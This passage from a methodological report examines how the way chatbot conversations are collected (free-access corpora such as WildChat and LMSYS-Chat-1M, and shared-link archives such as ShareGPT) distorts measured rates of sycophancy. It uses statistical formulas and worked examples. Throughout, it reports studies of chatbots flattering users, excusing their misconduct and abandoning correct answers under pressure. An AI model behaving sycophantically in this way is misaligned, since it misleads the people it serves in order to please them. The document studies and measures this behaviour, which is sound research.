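# Selection effects in shared and donated chatbot conversations, and what they do to estimates of sycophancy

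## How the way a conversation is collected changes the measured rate of sycophancy

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep records of users' conversations but show them to almost nobody, so outside researchers have to get conversations in other ways. Some free services record every conversation and release the logs. Some users share a conversation through a public link or post a screenshot, and a few export their whole history and donate it to a university. Each of these sources overrepresents some people and some kinds of conversation, so the rate of sycophancy measured in it can differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use.

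A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, through unwarranted agreement, praise or validation, at the expense of accuracy or candour. In an example from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), a user asks whether it was wrong to leave rubbish in a park, and the chatbot spares the user's feelings by defending the littering.

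### Sycophancy and its units

Researchers agree on the core of this definition but differ on what else it covers. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) includes any excessive or uncritical validation of a user's factual claims, judgements or feelings. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on "social sycophancy", the excessive protection of a user's face, which is the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. By this definition, a chatbot can be sycophantic without praising anyone if it withholds a correction the user needed.

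Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that relationship troubles and moral dilemmas, unlike factual claims, mostly have no right answer to check a chatbot's reply against. They therefore built an eight-item questionnaire about the chatbot's conduct, with items on flattery, eagerness to please and whether it questioned the user's assumptions. The choice of measure has large effects. According to Klem and Peters, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly tests explicit agreement with factual positions, but as the least sycophantic of the same models on *ELEPHANT*. Rates based on different definitions of sycophancy are not comparable, however good the samples are.

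The prevalence of sycophancy is the share of messages, conversations or users in a stated population that show it. These three rates can differ greatly on the same logs. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's messages are sycophantic, scattered at random, and that each user has fifty conversations with seven chatbot messages each, or 350 messages in total. Then about 7% of conversations (1 − 0.99^7) and 97% of users (1 − 0.99^350) would have at least one sycophantic message. Real sycophancy probably clusters in certain topics and users, which makes these differences smaller but does not eliminate them.

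Company figures for a different behaviour also show a higher rate per user than per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of the users active in a given week, but in only 0.03% of messages in the same traffic. The gap is wider in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which used logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of its codes for sycophancy marks messages in which the chatbot presents itself as uniquely able to understand or support the user. The code applied to 7.7% of chatbot messages for the average participant, yet 17 of the 19 participants had received at least five such messages.

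The measured rate depends on how messages are averaged across participants. Moore and colleagues calculated each person's rate and then took the mean, so someone with tens of thousands of messages counts no more than someone with a few hundred. Pooling all the messages gives heavy users more weight. For romantic messages from the chatbot, the participant average was 9.1%, but the pooled rate must be at least 11.5%, because 45,086 of 391,562 messages had that label and the total includes users' own messages. A similar difference in averaging may explain why the paper gives two figures for overall sycophancy, more than 80% of chatbot messages in the introduction and more than 70% in a chart of participant averages. Moore and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

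Annotators also miss some sycophancy when they read one message at a time. Du and colleagues describe models that disagree at first, then give in when the user presses them without a better argument. The final message looks like ordinary agreement when read alone, so an annotator would count it as sycophancy only after seeing the whole conversation.

### Five sources of distortion

A prevalence figure also needs a target population, the full set of conversations or users it describes, such as all ChatGPT conversations in a given month. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts a long-standing classification of survey errors to the records people leave on online platforms. The classification separates errors of measurement, where the record does not capture what the researcher meant to study, from errors of representation, where the recorded cases do not represent the target population.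 Chat logs contain both kinds of error. Five sources of error need separate treatment because correcting one does not correct the others.

People who volunteer their chatbot logs are not a representative sample of a platform's users, who are not representative of the public either. If the volunteers use chatbots more heavily than most people, or for different things, the measured rate of sycophancy will reflect their conversations and may not match the rate for other users.

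A representative group of people can still supply an unrepresentative set of conversations. Someone who publishes one conversation out of four hundred had a reason for picking it, perhaps that it was funny or alarming, or that it made them look clever. Sen and colleagues distinguish sampling users from sampling the traces that users leave, and warn against treating each trace as if it came from a different person. Without account identifiers, nobody can tell whether a thousand shared conversations came from a thousand people or from thirty.

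People may write differently when they know strangers will read their words. Survey respondents know they are being studied and may shade their answers towards what is socially acceptable. Sen and colleagues consider online traces better in this respect, because the people who leave them usually don't have a researcher in mind. Part of that advantage is lost when a chatbot asks its users for permission to publish their conversations. Those users may avoid discussing their marriages or medical worries, and if sycophantic replies are more common on such subjects, the measured rate falls. Chat histories that people donate after writing them largely avoid this problem, but the sample still depends on who chooses to donate.

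Conversations are filtered between collection and release. Companies, law and research ethics all restrict what is handed over, and researchers then discard what they cannot use. Dropping unreadable files may have little to do with sycophancy, but other filters are closely related to it. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which makes sense in a study of how delusional conversations unfold. However, the remaining logs cannot be used to estimate how common sycophancy is among chatbot users at large, or even among the people who volunteered.

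Finally, the measured rate may depend on the product used to reach the model. Many studies use a model's application programming interface (API), which lets developers send it text from their own software. Most of the public uses a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety layers and a memory of earlier chats. Klem and Peters tested whether this matters by submitting identical prompts both ways to four chatbots. They took the prompts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. One set held 1,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the replies for validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing of events. The other set held 1,000 quarrels, each told once from each side, and a model counted as sycophantic if it absolved both parties.

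With the four measures pooled, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases on its website and 63.6% through the API. Claude's gap was similar (63.8% and 45.4%), and Gemini's was smaller (57.4% and 47.1%). DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website (60.5%) than through the API (68.3%), and this gap was wider on the measure of absolving both parties (43.0% and 82.3%). The prompts were the same, so differences between groups of users can't explain these gaps.

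The direction of the difference between API and app can't be relied on, even within one company. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters review, used simulated twenty-turn conversations and found GPT-4o somewhat more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT. The levels in the Reddit experiment also don't measure everyday prevalence, because most of its prompts came from people whom other readers had already judged to be in the wrong. The gap between API and app still matters for chat logs, because a research site that connects to a model through its API may record a different product from the one in the company's app.

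Unusual people, unusual conversations and filters before release affect which conversations enter the collection, but not how those conversations went. Observing users or giving them a different product changes the conversations themselves. The formulas below cover only selection, so they cannot recover the reply a user would have received from the ordinary app.

### The size of a selection effect

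A selection effect is a difference between the observed rate and the true rate that arises because some conversations are more likely than others to be collected. To calculate its size, let Y be 1 if a conversation in the target population is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. The mean of Y is the true rate, p. Each conversation also has a probability π of being collected.

In a large collection, the number of conversations will be close to the sum of all the π. The number of sycophantic ones will be close to the sum of π over those conversations where Y is 1, which is the sum of πY. Dividing the second by the first gives

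observed rate = mean(πY) / mean(π)

Now subtract the true rate, mean(Y), and bring both terms over the same denominator:

observed rate − true rate = (mean(πY) − mean(π) × mean(Y)) / mean(π) = Cov(Y, π) / mean(π)

Cov(Y, π) is the covariance of sycophancy and inclusion probability. It is positive when sycophantic conversations are more likely than average to be included, negative when they are less likely, and zero when the two are uncorrelated. Halving every π halves both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so a low chance of inclusion doesn't bias the estimate unless π is correlated with Y. Meng (2018) shows in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that the formula is exact if we replace π with a record of whether each conversation was included. With probabilities, it is a good approximation for large collections.

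Anthropic reported a sycophancy rate of 9% for people seeking personal guidance from Claude (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that were the true rate, 10,000 conversations would include 900 sycophantic ones. If users then published 5% of those and 1% of the other 9,100, the public collection would hold 45 sycophantic conversations and 91 others, a measured rate of 33%. The covariance formula gives the same result. Dividing the covariance (0.00328) by the mean inclusion probability (0.0136) gives a bias of 24 percentage points, on top of the true 9.

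Publishing rates of 0.5% and 0.1% would have produced the same 33%. All that counts is the selection ratio, r, which is how many times likelier a sycophantic conversation is to enter the collection than a non-sycophantic one. Sycophantic conversations make up a share p of the population and enter with relative weight r. The others make up 1 − p and enter with weight 1. Hence

observed rate = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

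| Selection ratio r | True rate 1% | True rate 9% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 16.5% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 33.1% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 49.7% | 81.1% |

If sycophantic conversations are r times as likely to be collected as other conversations, then at r = 10 a true sycophancy rate of 9% appears as about 50%. Selection multiplies the rate by almost r when sycophancy is rare, and by less when it is common, because the observed rate cannot exceed 100%. An observed rate of 9% could therefore reflect a true rate of 9% with no selection, or a true rate of about 1% with r = 10. Given an observed rate and a plausible range for r, researchers can calculate bounds on the true rate.

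The selection ratio can exceed 1 even if nobody notices the sycophancy. Suppose personal advice makes up a tenth of a chatbot's traffic and is sycophantic 45% of the time, while everything else is sycophantic 5% of the time. The overall rate is 9%. If people are five times as likely to share advice as anything else, regardless of how flattering the reply was, the observed rate is 19%. The selection ratio is then about 2.4, because of topic alone. The ratio also depends on the unit being counted. A collection that favours long conversations will tend to have a ratio above 1 per conversation, because a long conversation has more replies that could be sycophantic.

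### Why a larger collection does not help

The sample size appears nowhere in the selection-ratio formula. Meng's identity explains why, and it puts a price on the problem. Let f be the fraction of the population that the collection contains, and let ρ be the correlation, across the whole population, between being sycophantic and being in the collection. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the in-or-out record is √(f(1 − f)) and its mean is f, so the bias formula turns into

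observed rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y, or √(p(1 − p)) for a yes/no outcome. Meng reads the three factors as the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem. The identity is pure algebra and holds for any collection, random or not. Under random sampling the correlation is tiny, of the order of one over the square root of the population size, and it shrinks as the population grows. Nothing forces it to do so when users decide for themselves what to share.

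Apply this to one million conversations out of a billion, with a correlation of 0.005. The fraction f is 0.001, so the middle factor is about 31.6, and for a true rate of 9% σ is 0.286. The product is 0.045: the collection shows 13.5% where the truth is 9%. To see what such a collection is worth, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error. The answer is roughly

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

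which here comes to 40. A million self-selected conversations tell as much about the rate as 40 drawn at random. The correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, but at this sampling fraction it amounts to a selection ratio of about 1.6, well short of the 5 and 10 in the examples above. At a ratio of 5, the million conversations would be worth between one and two random ones.

Meng used a large online survey from the 2016 American presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so to the pollsters. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The correlation could well be larger for chat logs, where people often choose what to share because of what the chatbot wrote.

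A larger sample makes the estimate look more precise but does not remove the selection error. For a million conversations with an observed rate of 13.5%, the textbook margin of error is about 0.07 percentage points either way, which gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. Meng writes, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Ten million conversations out of ten billion, with the same correlation between being collected and being sycophantic, would still give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 40. Drawing ten million from the original billion would not help either if the additional conversations arrive by the same route with the same selection ratio, because the correlation then rises with the fraction collected and the error stays at 4.5 points.

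*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the common faith in large samples to the exceptional case of near-complete coverage. A sample of 99% of a population will give almost the right answer even if the selection was somewhat biased. This protection weakens quickly as coverage falls. Meng calculates that a sample of half the population is worth no more than 400 random cases when the correlation between being included and the value being measured is 0.05.

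Researchers cannot estimate the correlation between inclusion and sycophancy from the collection alone, because it contains no direct information about how the excluded conversations differ. They need outside data, such as the vote counts Meng used, or a random sample of the same traffic. Errors by the language models that label sycophancy are a separate problem, because the identity assumes that every recorded value is correct. The labelling model of Moore and colleagues matched the human majority in only 77.9% of the checks.

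## WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M: free chatbots offered in exchange for the logs

Researchers built WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two of the largest public collections of chatbot conversations, by running free chatbot services open to anyone and publishing the logs. The selection effects come from who uses such a site, what they use it for, and which conversations researchers later remove. Users did not choose individual conversations to share, so neither corpus favours exchanges that somebody found funny or alarming.

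### How researchers built the two corpora

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers post AI demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, both through the API. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to accept terms about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm in a pop-up window that the researchers could publish it. The 2024 release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 76% of them are with GPT-3.5, partly because the team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

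Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from the text. The team also replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that lets others link conversations from the same connection without learning the address.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* on their own website between April and August 2023, from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors could talk to one of 25 models, compare two models of their choice, or use Chatbot Arena to compare two models without knowing which they were. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, and again nobody had to register. The team regularly published rankings of the models to keep people coming back.

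The site's default model was Vicuna, an open model. Vicuna-13B appeared in 490,712 of the conversations, while GPT-4 appeared in 7,304. A sycophancy rate for the whole corpus would therefore mostly describe Vicuna and other small open models from 2023.

Zhao and colleagues deleted identifying details from the WildChat conversations but kept the conversations themselves, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried to remove any conversation with such details from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel is probably more likely to name a person than someone who asks for a sorting algorithm. If so, Zheng and colleagues removed some of the conversations where sycophancy matters most.

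Both teams warned that their users were unusual. Zhao and colleagues thought that most of theirs were connected to the IT world, because of where the chatbot was hosted, and noted that people had posted the link on several Reddit forums. They therefore expected many coding questions, but when they classified 1,000 conversations, coding made up 6.7% of opening prompts in English, and help with writing, including fiction, made up 61.9%. Zheng and colleagues described their users as mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. Questions about coding and software dominated their corpus.

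Toxic content was common in both datasets. In WildChat, at least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's replies. Of the user messages flagged by one of the classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool, 88.5% were flagged as sexual. Zhao and colleagues suspected that a chatbot without registration attracts people who want to write things they would avoid on a site where they can be identified. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged at least one message in about 5% of conversations, and Zheng and colleagues believed that it missed many more.

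Zheng and colleagues also deliberately kept duplicates so that the data would reflect real traffic. When they sorted a sample of prompts into twenty topics, two topics contained many near-identical messages, which they thought someone might have generated with a script and submitted in batches. This problem was much larger in later WildChat data.

### Automated traffic in WildChat-4.8M

The current release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025. Potts and Sudhof (2026) report in *A paradox of AI fluency* that its non-toxic part has 3,199,860 conversations, with models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. If the 4.8 million in the name counts the whole release, the non-toxic part leaves out a third of the conversations.

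Much of what remains did not come from people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) called a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the dataset began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which accounted for 39% of the dataset. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. The second, with 145,547, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others are instructions to sort job advertisements, translate recipes into French or label terms in financial texts. Developers seem to have been using the free chatbot instead of a paid API.

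Templated traffic can greatly change a sycophancy rate. If 9% of the other conversations are sycophantic and none of the templated ones are, the rate for the full dataset is 0.61 × 9%, or 5.5%, even though the chatbot behaved no differently towards the people who talked to it. Templates would also make it easy for a classifier to recognise which corpus a conversation came from, which would complicate reweighting.

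The problem is worst in the newest data. Of the ten most common templates, all but the Midjourney one appear in bursts after September 2024. Even after removing every templated conversation, Hicke and Tomlinson saw implausible spikes in users and conversations, so they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis, which a researcher studying recent models could not do.

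Potts and Sudhof handled the same traffic differently. To study how skilfully people use AI, they drew about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025, and had language models label 26,958 of them. They then removed 4,335 Midjourney conversations and 1,654 from Blockman Go, which left 20,969. The Midjourney prompts made up 16% of their sample but, by Hicke and Tomlinson's count, only about 4.5% of the dataset, probably because Potts and Sudhof took the same number of conversations from every month. The Midjourney prompts mostly date from quieter months, when each conversation was more likely to be drawn. A sample that is random within each month can therefore still give a different rate from the whole dataset.

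Potts and Sudhof see no single right answer to whether such conversations belong in the data, because real AI services receive bulk traffic. An estimate of sycophancy should include automated requests if it is meant to cover everything a model writes, and exclude them if it is meant to cover only what people hear from chatbots.

Other exclusions are harder to judge. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), by the same two researchers, uses 100,000 of the 478,498 English conversations in the older, one-million release. The sample excludes conversations in which the model refused at once and those labelled adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. These exclusions suit a study of how chatbots fail at ordinary tasks, but they would change a sycophancy rate. If 90 of 1,000 conversations are sycophantic and another 100 are plain refusals, dropping the refusals raises the rate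 from 9% to 10%. Dropping explicit conversations could raise or lower it, depending on whether a model that plays along with a sexual fantasy counts as sycophantic.

### WildChat users compared with Bing Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson could compare WildChat with the logs of a mainstream chatbot, which outsiders rarely see. They used 2024 conversations from the English-language version of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. To follow people from their first conversation, they excluded anyone who had used it between January and March, then studied the remaining users' conversations from April to September.

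The researchers drew two samples. The first took about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in all, and represents the overall traffic of these new users. The second followed 11,905 people, with about 250 chosen at random from those active on one day, about 250 from those active on two days, and so on up to fifty or more. Heavy users are therefore far more common in the second sample than on the service itself. The sample is still suitable for comparing light users with heavy ones, but an average over all 11,905 would not describe the typical Copilot user.

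Copilot's overall traffic had a different mix of tasks from WildChat's. Simple fact lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations over the period, and from 32.2% to 16.6% of WildChat conversations before September 2024. Requests to write or rewrite a text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% in Copilot and from 22.8% to 55.3% in WildChat. WildChat's mix changed so much that samples from different months could produce different sycophancy rates for this reason alone.

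Light users (active on up to ten days) and heavy users (active on 26 or more) also talked about different subjects. The table gives the share of conversations on some of these subjects.

| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
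| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

Even people who used WildChat on only a few days resembled Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones in programming, writing and travel. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the overall difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Across all thirty subjects, the divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.28 for light users and 0.19 for heavy users. For the type of task, it was 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat is closer to the heavy users on both measures but is not a good match for them either.

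The Copilot data gives little evidence that ordinary users come to resemble WildChat's as they gain experience. Heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little over the six months. Most of the change in overall traffic came from new users whose habits differed.

Part of the gap between the datasets comes from differences between the products rather than their users. A chatbot inside a search engine attracts quick lookups, so WildChat might look less unusual if compared with ChatGPT. Hicke and Tomlinson also had to treat each hashed IP address in WildChat as one person, so someone who changes networks counts as several people, and people who share a network count as one. This weakens the comparison between light and heavy WildChat users but does not affect the dataset's totals.

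The most important limitation for sycophancy is that none of the thirty subjects is personal advice or relationships. A conversation about a failing marriage might end up under health, small talk or "other". So the comparison shows that WildChat has too much fiction and code, but it can't show whether the dataset has too few conversations in which people want to hear that they were right.

How users behave when the chatbot is wrong also matters. Hicke and Tomlinson call WildChat's users "power" users because of the tasks they bring. Potts and Sudhof instead looked at conduct, such as whether users questioned answers and refined their requests, and rated very few WildChat users as highly skilled. Both findings can be true, since a person may bring a demanding task and accept the first reply. But passive users give a model few chances to show one form of sycophancy, abandoning a correct answer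 under pressure.

### What a chatbot without memory leaves out

WildChat's chatbot also differed from the apps most people use. It had no accounts, and so no memory of earlier conversations. Its conversations averaged about 2.5 exchanges, and 59% consisted of a single prompt and reply.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how longer interaction with a user affects a model's replies. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, all in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole" posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o graded the replies and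 matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of the cases checked.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a "memory profile", a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the conversation. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
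|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Memory profiles had the largest effect in three of the five models. Llama 4 Scout responded to the full conversation instead, but that result excludes 38% of the students' conversations because they made the model produce gibberish. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either kind of context.

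Sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini, so knowledge of the user can't explain all of the increase. The prompt that supplied the memory profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction had more influence than the facts about the student. Commercial apps may build and use memories differently, and researchers can't test those features through the API.

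The study also covered a second kind of sycophancy, in which a model explains political topics from the user's point of view. The students rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their politics. Context alone made no significant difference. The match was closer only when the model had correctly inferred the student's views, which a chatbot can seldom do from one or two prompts.

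WildChat's replies mostly belong in the "no context" column of the table. GPT 4.1 Mini is the newest model in WildChat-4.8M, so for that model the 16 points give a rough idea of what the corpus may miss when people ask for personal advice. The figure comes from students and ten dilemmas, so it should not be added to a rate for conversations in general.

### Access through an API

WildChat's chatbots used OpenAI's models through the API, without ChatGPT's instructions and safety layers. Klem and Peters found more sycophancy on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini than through their APIs. This would suggest that WildChat understates the rate of sycophancy, but the detailed results make that less certain.

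The gap depended on the kind of sycophancy. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing of events 29.9 percentage points more often on its website and sided with both parties to the same quarrel 24.2 points more often, but it was no more likely to validate the user's feelings or conduct. Claude's largest gap, 31.2 points, was in softening its criticism. Gemini accepted the user's framing 4.5 points less often on its website, and DeepSeek sided with both parties much less often on its website. Klem and Peters sent every prompt to the websites three times, and the results led to the same conclusion each time in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so chance variation between replies is unlikely to explain the gaps.

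Those models date from 2026, but the earlier test by Kirgis and colleagues used models closer in age to those in WildChat. It scored how intensely the chatbot praised the user. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored 0.77 and 0.78. A corpus collected through the API might therefore overstate the overt praise ChatGPT users saw in the GPT-4o period. Because the gap differs between models, no single correction for access mode would work across WildChat's two years of data.

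For LMSYS-Chat-1M the question hardly arises in half the cases, because Vicuna had no popular app with which to compare it.

### The nearest published figures

The papers that introduced the two corpora measured toxicity, not sycophancy. *Invisible Failures* comes closer, although it gives no sycophancy rate. Its labelling models flagged some kind of failure in 63% of the 100,000 conversations, and in 79% of those failures the user showed no sign of noticing. In one common type, which Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Some of these cases may be sycophantic, if the chatbot built on a user's mistaken belief, but many will be plain errors. The 79% figure shows that searching the logs for complaints would miss most failures.

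The models also tagged whether the chatbot validated the user and whether the user was seeking validation. Potts and Sudhof report how well the labellers agreed on these tags, and from this it is possible to work out roughly how often they used them. On the chatbot's validation, they agreed in 99% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

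With these values, chance agreement is about 98.2%. Two labellers would agree that often by chance only if both rarely applied the tag, here in about 1% of cases. The published figures are rounded, so the frequency could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.3%. The same calculation gives about 3% for users who sought validation, where agreement was 97% and kappa was 0.46.

Neither number measures how common sycophancy is. The first includes validation that the user deserved, and omits replies that left a mistake uncorrected without showing warmth. Both also come from conversations that remained after the exclusions. Still, they suggest that few people came to WildChat for reassurance.

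Any rate from these logs will also describe models that most people no longer use. When Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single-prompt requests to newer models, failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Researchers could update a sycophancy estimate in the same way, but it would still reflect the original users and their choice of subjects. The method would not work for longer conversations, where each message depends on the reply before it.

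### Why the rate may be too low or too high

Several features of free-access corpora probably lower the measured rate of sycophancy. Requests for a Python function or a product description leave little room for flattery. Users who have just agreed to have their conversations published may avoid discussing private troubles. The conversations are also short, which lowers the rate most when it is measured per conversation. In the earlier example, where 1% of messages are sycophantic, the share of conversations containing one falls from about 7% at seven replies to about 2.5% at two or three. Donated account histories can be used to check how much longer ordinary conversations run.

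These effects can add up. The chatbot in the earlier example is sycophantic in 45% of advice conversations, which are a tenth of its traffic, and in 5% of all others, so its true rate is again 9%. If advice makes up only 4% of the human conversations in a free-access corpus, the rate among those human conversations is 6.6%. If templated requests with no sycophancy then fill 39% of the corpus, the measured rate drops to 4.0%, a selection ratio of about 0.4.

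Anonymity and testing have the opposite effect. People who don't have to give their name may confess things, or seek approval for things, that they wouldn't mention on an account in their own name. Some visitors want to test a free chatbot and may make false claims or insist that a correct answer is wrong, which produces more sycophancy than ordinary questions would. Chatbot Arena gives visitors a particular reason to run such tests because it invites them to judge models against each other.

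A few such users could cancel the effect of the missing advice. In the example, if one in sixteen human conversations were a test of this kind, with a 45% sycophancy rate, the overall rate among human conversations would return from 6.6% to 9%. Nobody could tell from the total that two errors had offset each other. The sexual role play that makes up much of the toxic content adds less to the rate than it might seem to if sycophancy means a loss of accuracy or candour, because a model that writes the scene a user asked for has not misled anyone. Under a looser definition that counts any eagerness to please, the same conversations could raise the rate considerably.

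The case that WildChat leads to an underestimate of sycophancy is stronger than the case that it leads to an overestimate. The templated and short conversations can be counted, and the missing memory made a measurable difference to one of the models in the corpus. The case for an overestimate rests mainly on the makers' beliefs about their users, and nobody has counted how many users were testing the model. Removing templated conversations and reporting separate rates for single exchanges and longer conversations would eliminate part of the error, but not the part caused by missing memory or by subjects that users avoided.

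The net selection effect in LMSYS-Chat-1M is harder to predict. Its users were more openly there to test models, which could outweigh the abundance of coding questions. A researcher could help settle this by labeling, before looking at any replies, how many prompts contain a deliberate falsehood or an unfounded objection.

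## ShareGPT, ShareChat and the Washington Post archive: conversations users published by link

Most popular chatbots let a user turn a conversation into a web page that anyone with the address can read. Researchers and journalists have collected well over a hundred thousand of these pages. People usually decide to share a link after reading the reply, so their choice can depend on what the chatbot wrote, including how flattering it was. WildChat users, by contrast, agreed to publication before they typed anything.

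### From a private chat to a dataset

First, the user has to find an exchange worth showing to someone. This favours replies that were useful, funny, alarming or pleasing, and leaves out most routine ones. To create a link, the user then has to know about the feature and be willing to show the conversation, and one embarrassing message may be enough to put them off.

A collector must then be able to find the page. For most of these datasets, collectors found pages through the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of saved web pages. Web crawlers usually can't find links sent in private messages, so the archive probably over-represents links posted on forums and social media.

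Some users published more widely than they meant to. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) described 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the archive and reported that people thought they were making a temporary link for a friend or colleague. ChatGPT also had an option that let search engines find shared conversations. Willison's *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying the company removed the option in August 2025 because it made accidental sharing too easy. People who shared by accident still chose which conversation to share, but they chose it for a smaller audience.

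Finally, someone has to retrieve the page, which is not always possible. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, found 123,961 links to shared conversations and retrieved 102,627 of them. They retrieved 86% of the ChatGPT conversations, 60% of the Gemini conversations and nearly all of the Microsoft Copilot conversations. Some pages had disappeared because of changes in company policy or users' privacy settings, and others failed for technical reasons. If users took down conversations they regretted sharing, the missing pages are not a random subset.

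The overall selection ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose users are twice as likely to share a sycophantic conversation as any other. Once shared, it is 1.5 times as likely to reach the archive, but 0.8 times as likely to remain available. The overall ratio is then 2 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 2.4, so a true sycophancy rate of 9% would appear as 19%.

Most of the collections discussed below draw on the same archive and may contain many of the same conversations. Similar results from two of them only weakly confirm each other, because both collections share the archive's selection biases.

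### ShareGPT

ShareGPT, the best-known early collection, came from a free Chrome extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations in 2022 and 2023. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) used two versions, downloaded in April and June 2023, the larger of which had about 92,000 conversations. Contributors had to install a tool made for sharing, so ShareGPT probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

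In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label the tasks in 1,000 random ShareGPT conversations and several thousand from WildChat. Explanations, fact-finding and code generation dominated ShareGPT and were much more common there than in WildChat. The researchers thought this was probably because users had picked which conversations to share. That would make sense if people mainly published answers that others could use. Such answers leave less room for flattery than a discussion of someone's marriage, so users' choices probably lowered the rate of sycophancy in ShareGPT.

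The comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing, however, because WildChat has its own unusual users. Story generation was the most common task in Mireshghallah and colleagues' unfiltered WildChat sample. When they took only one conversation per IP address, explanations were the most common, which means a few heavy users had produced much of the fiction. Part of the difference between the two collections may reflect those users rather than what ShareGPT's users chose to publish.

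### ShareChat

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, built a newer and broader collection by searching the Internet Archive for URLs in the formats that five platforms use for public conversation pages. They had seen links on X, Reddit and Discord but judged that monitoring each site would take too much work. The collection has 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, with 660,293 pairs of user messages and replies.

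| Platform | Conversations | Share of corpus | Average exchanges | Period covered |
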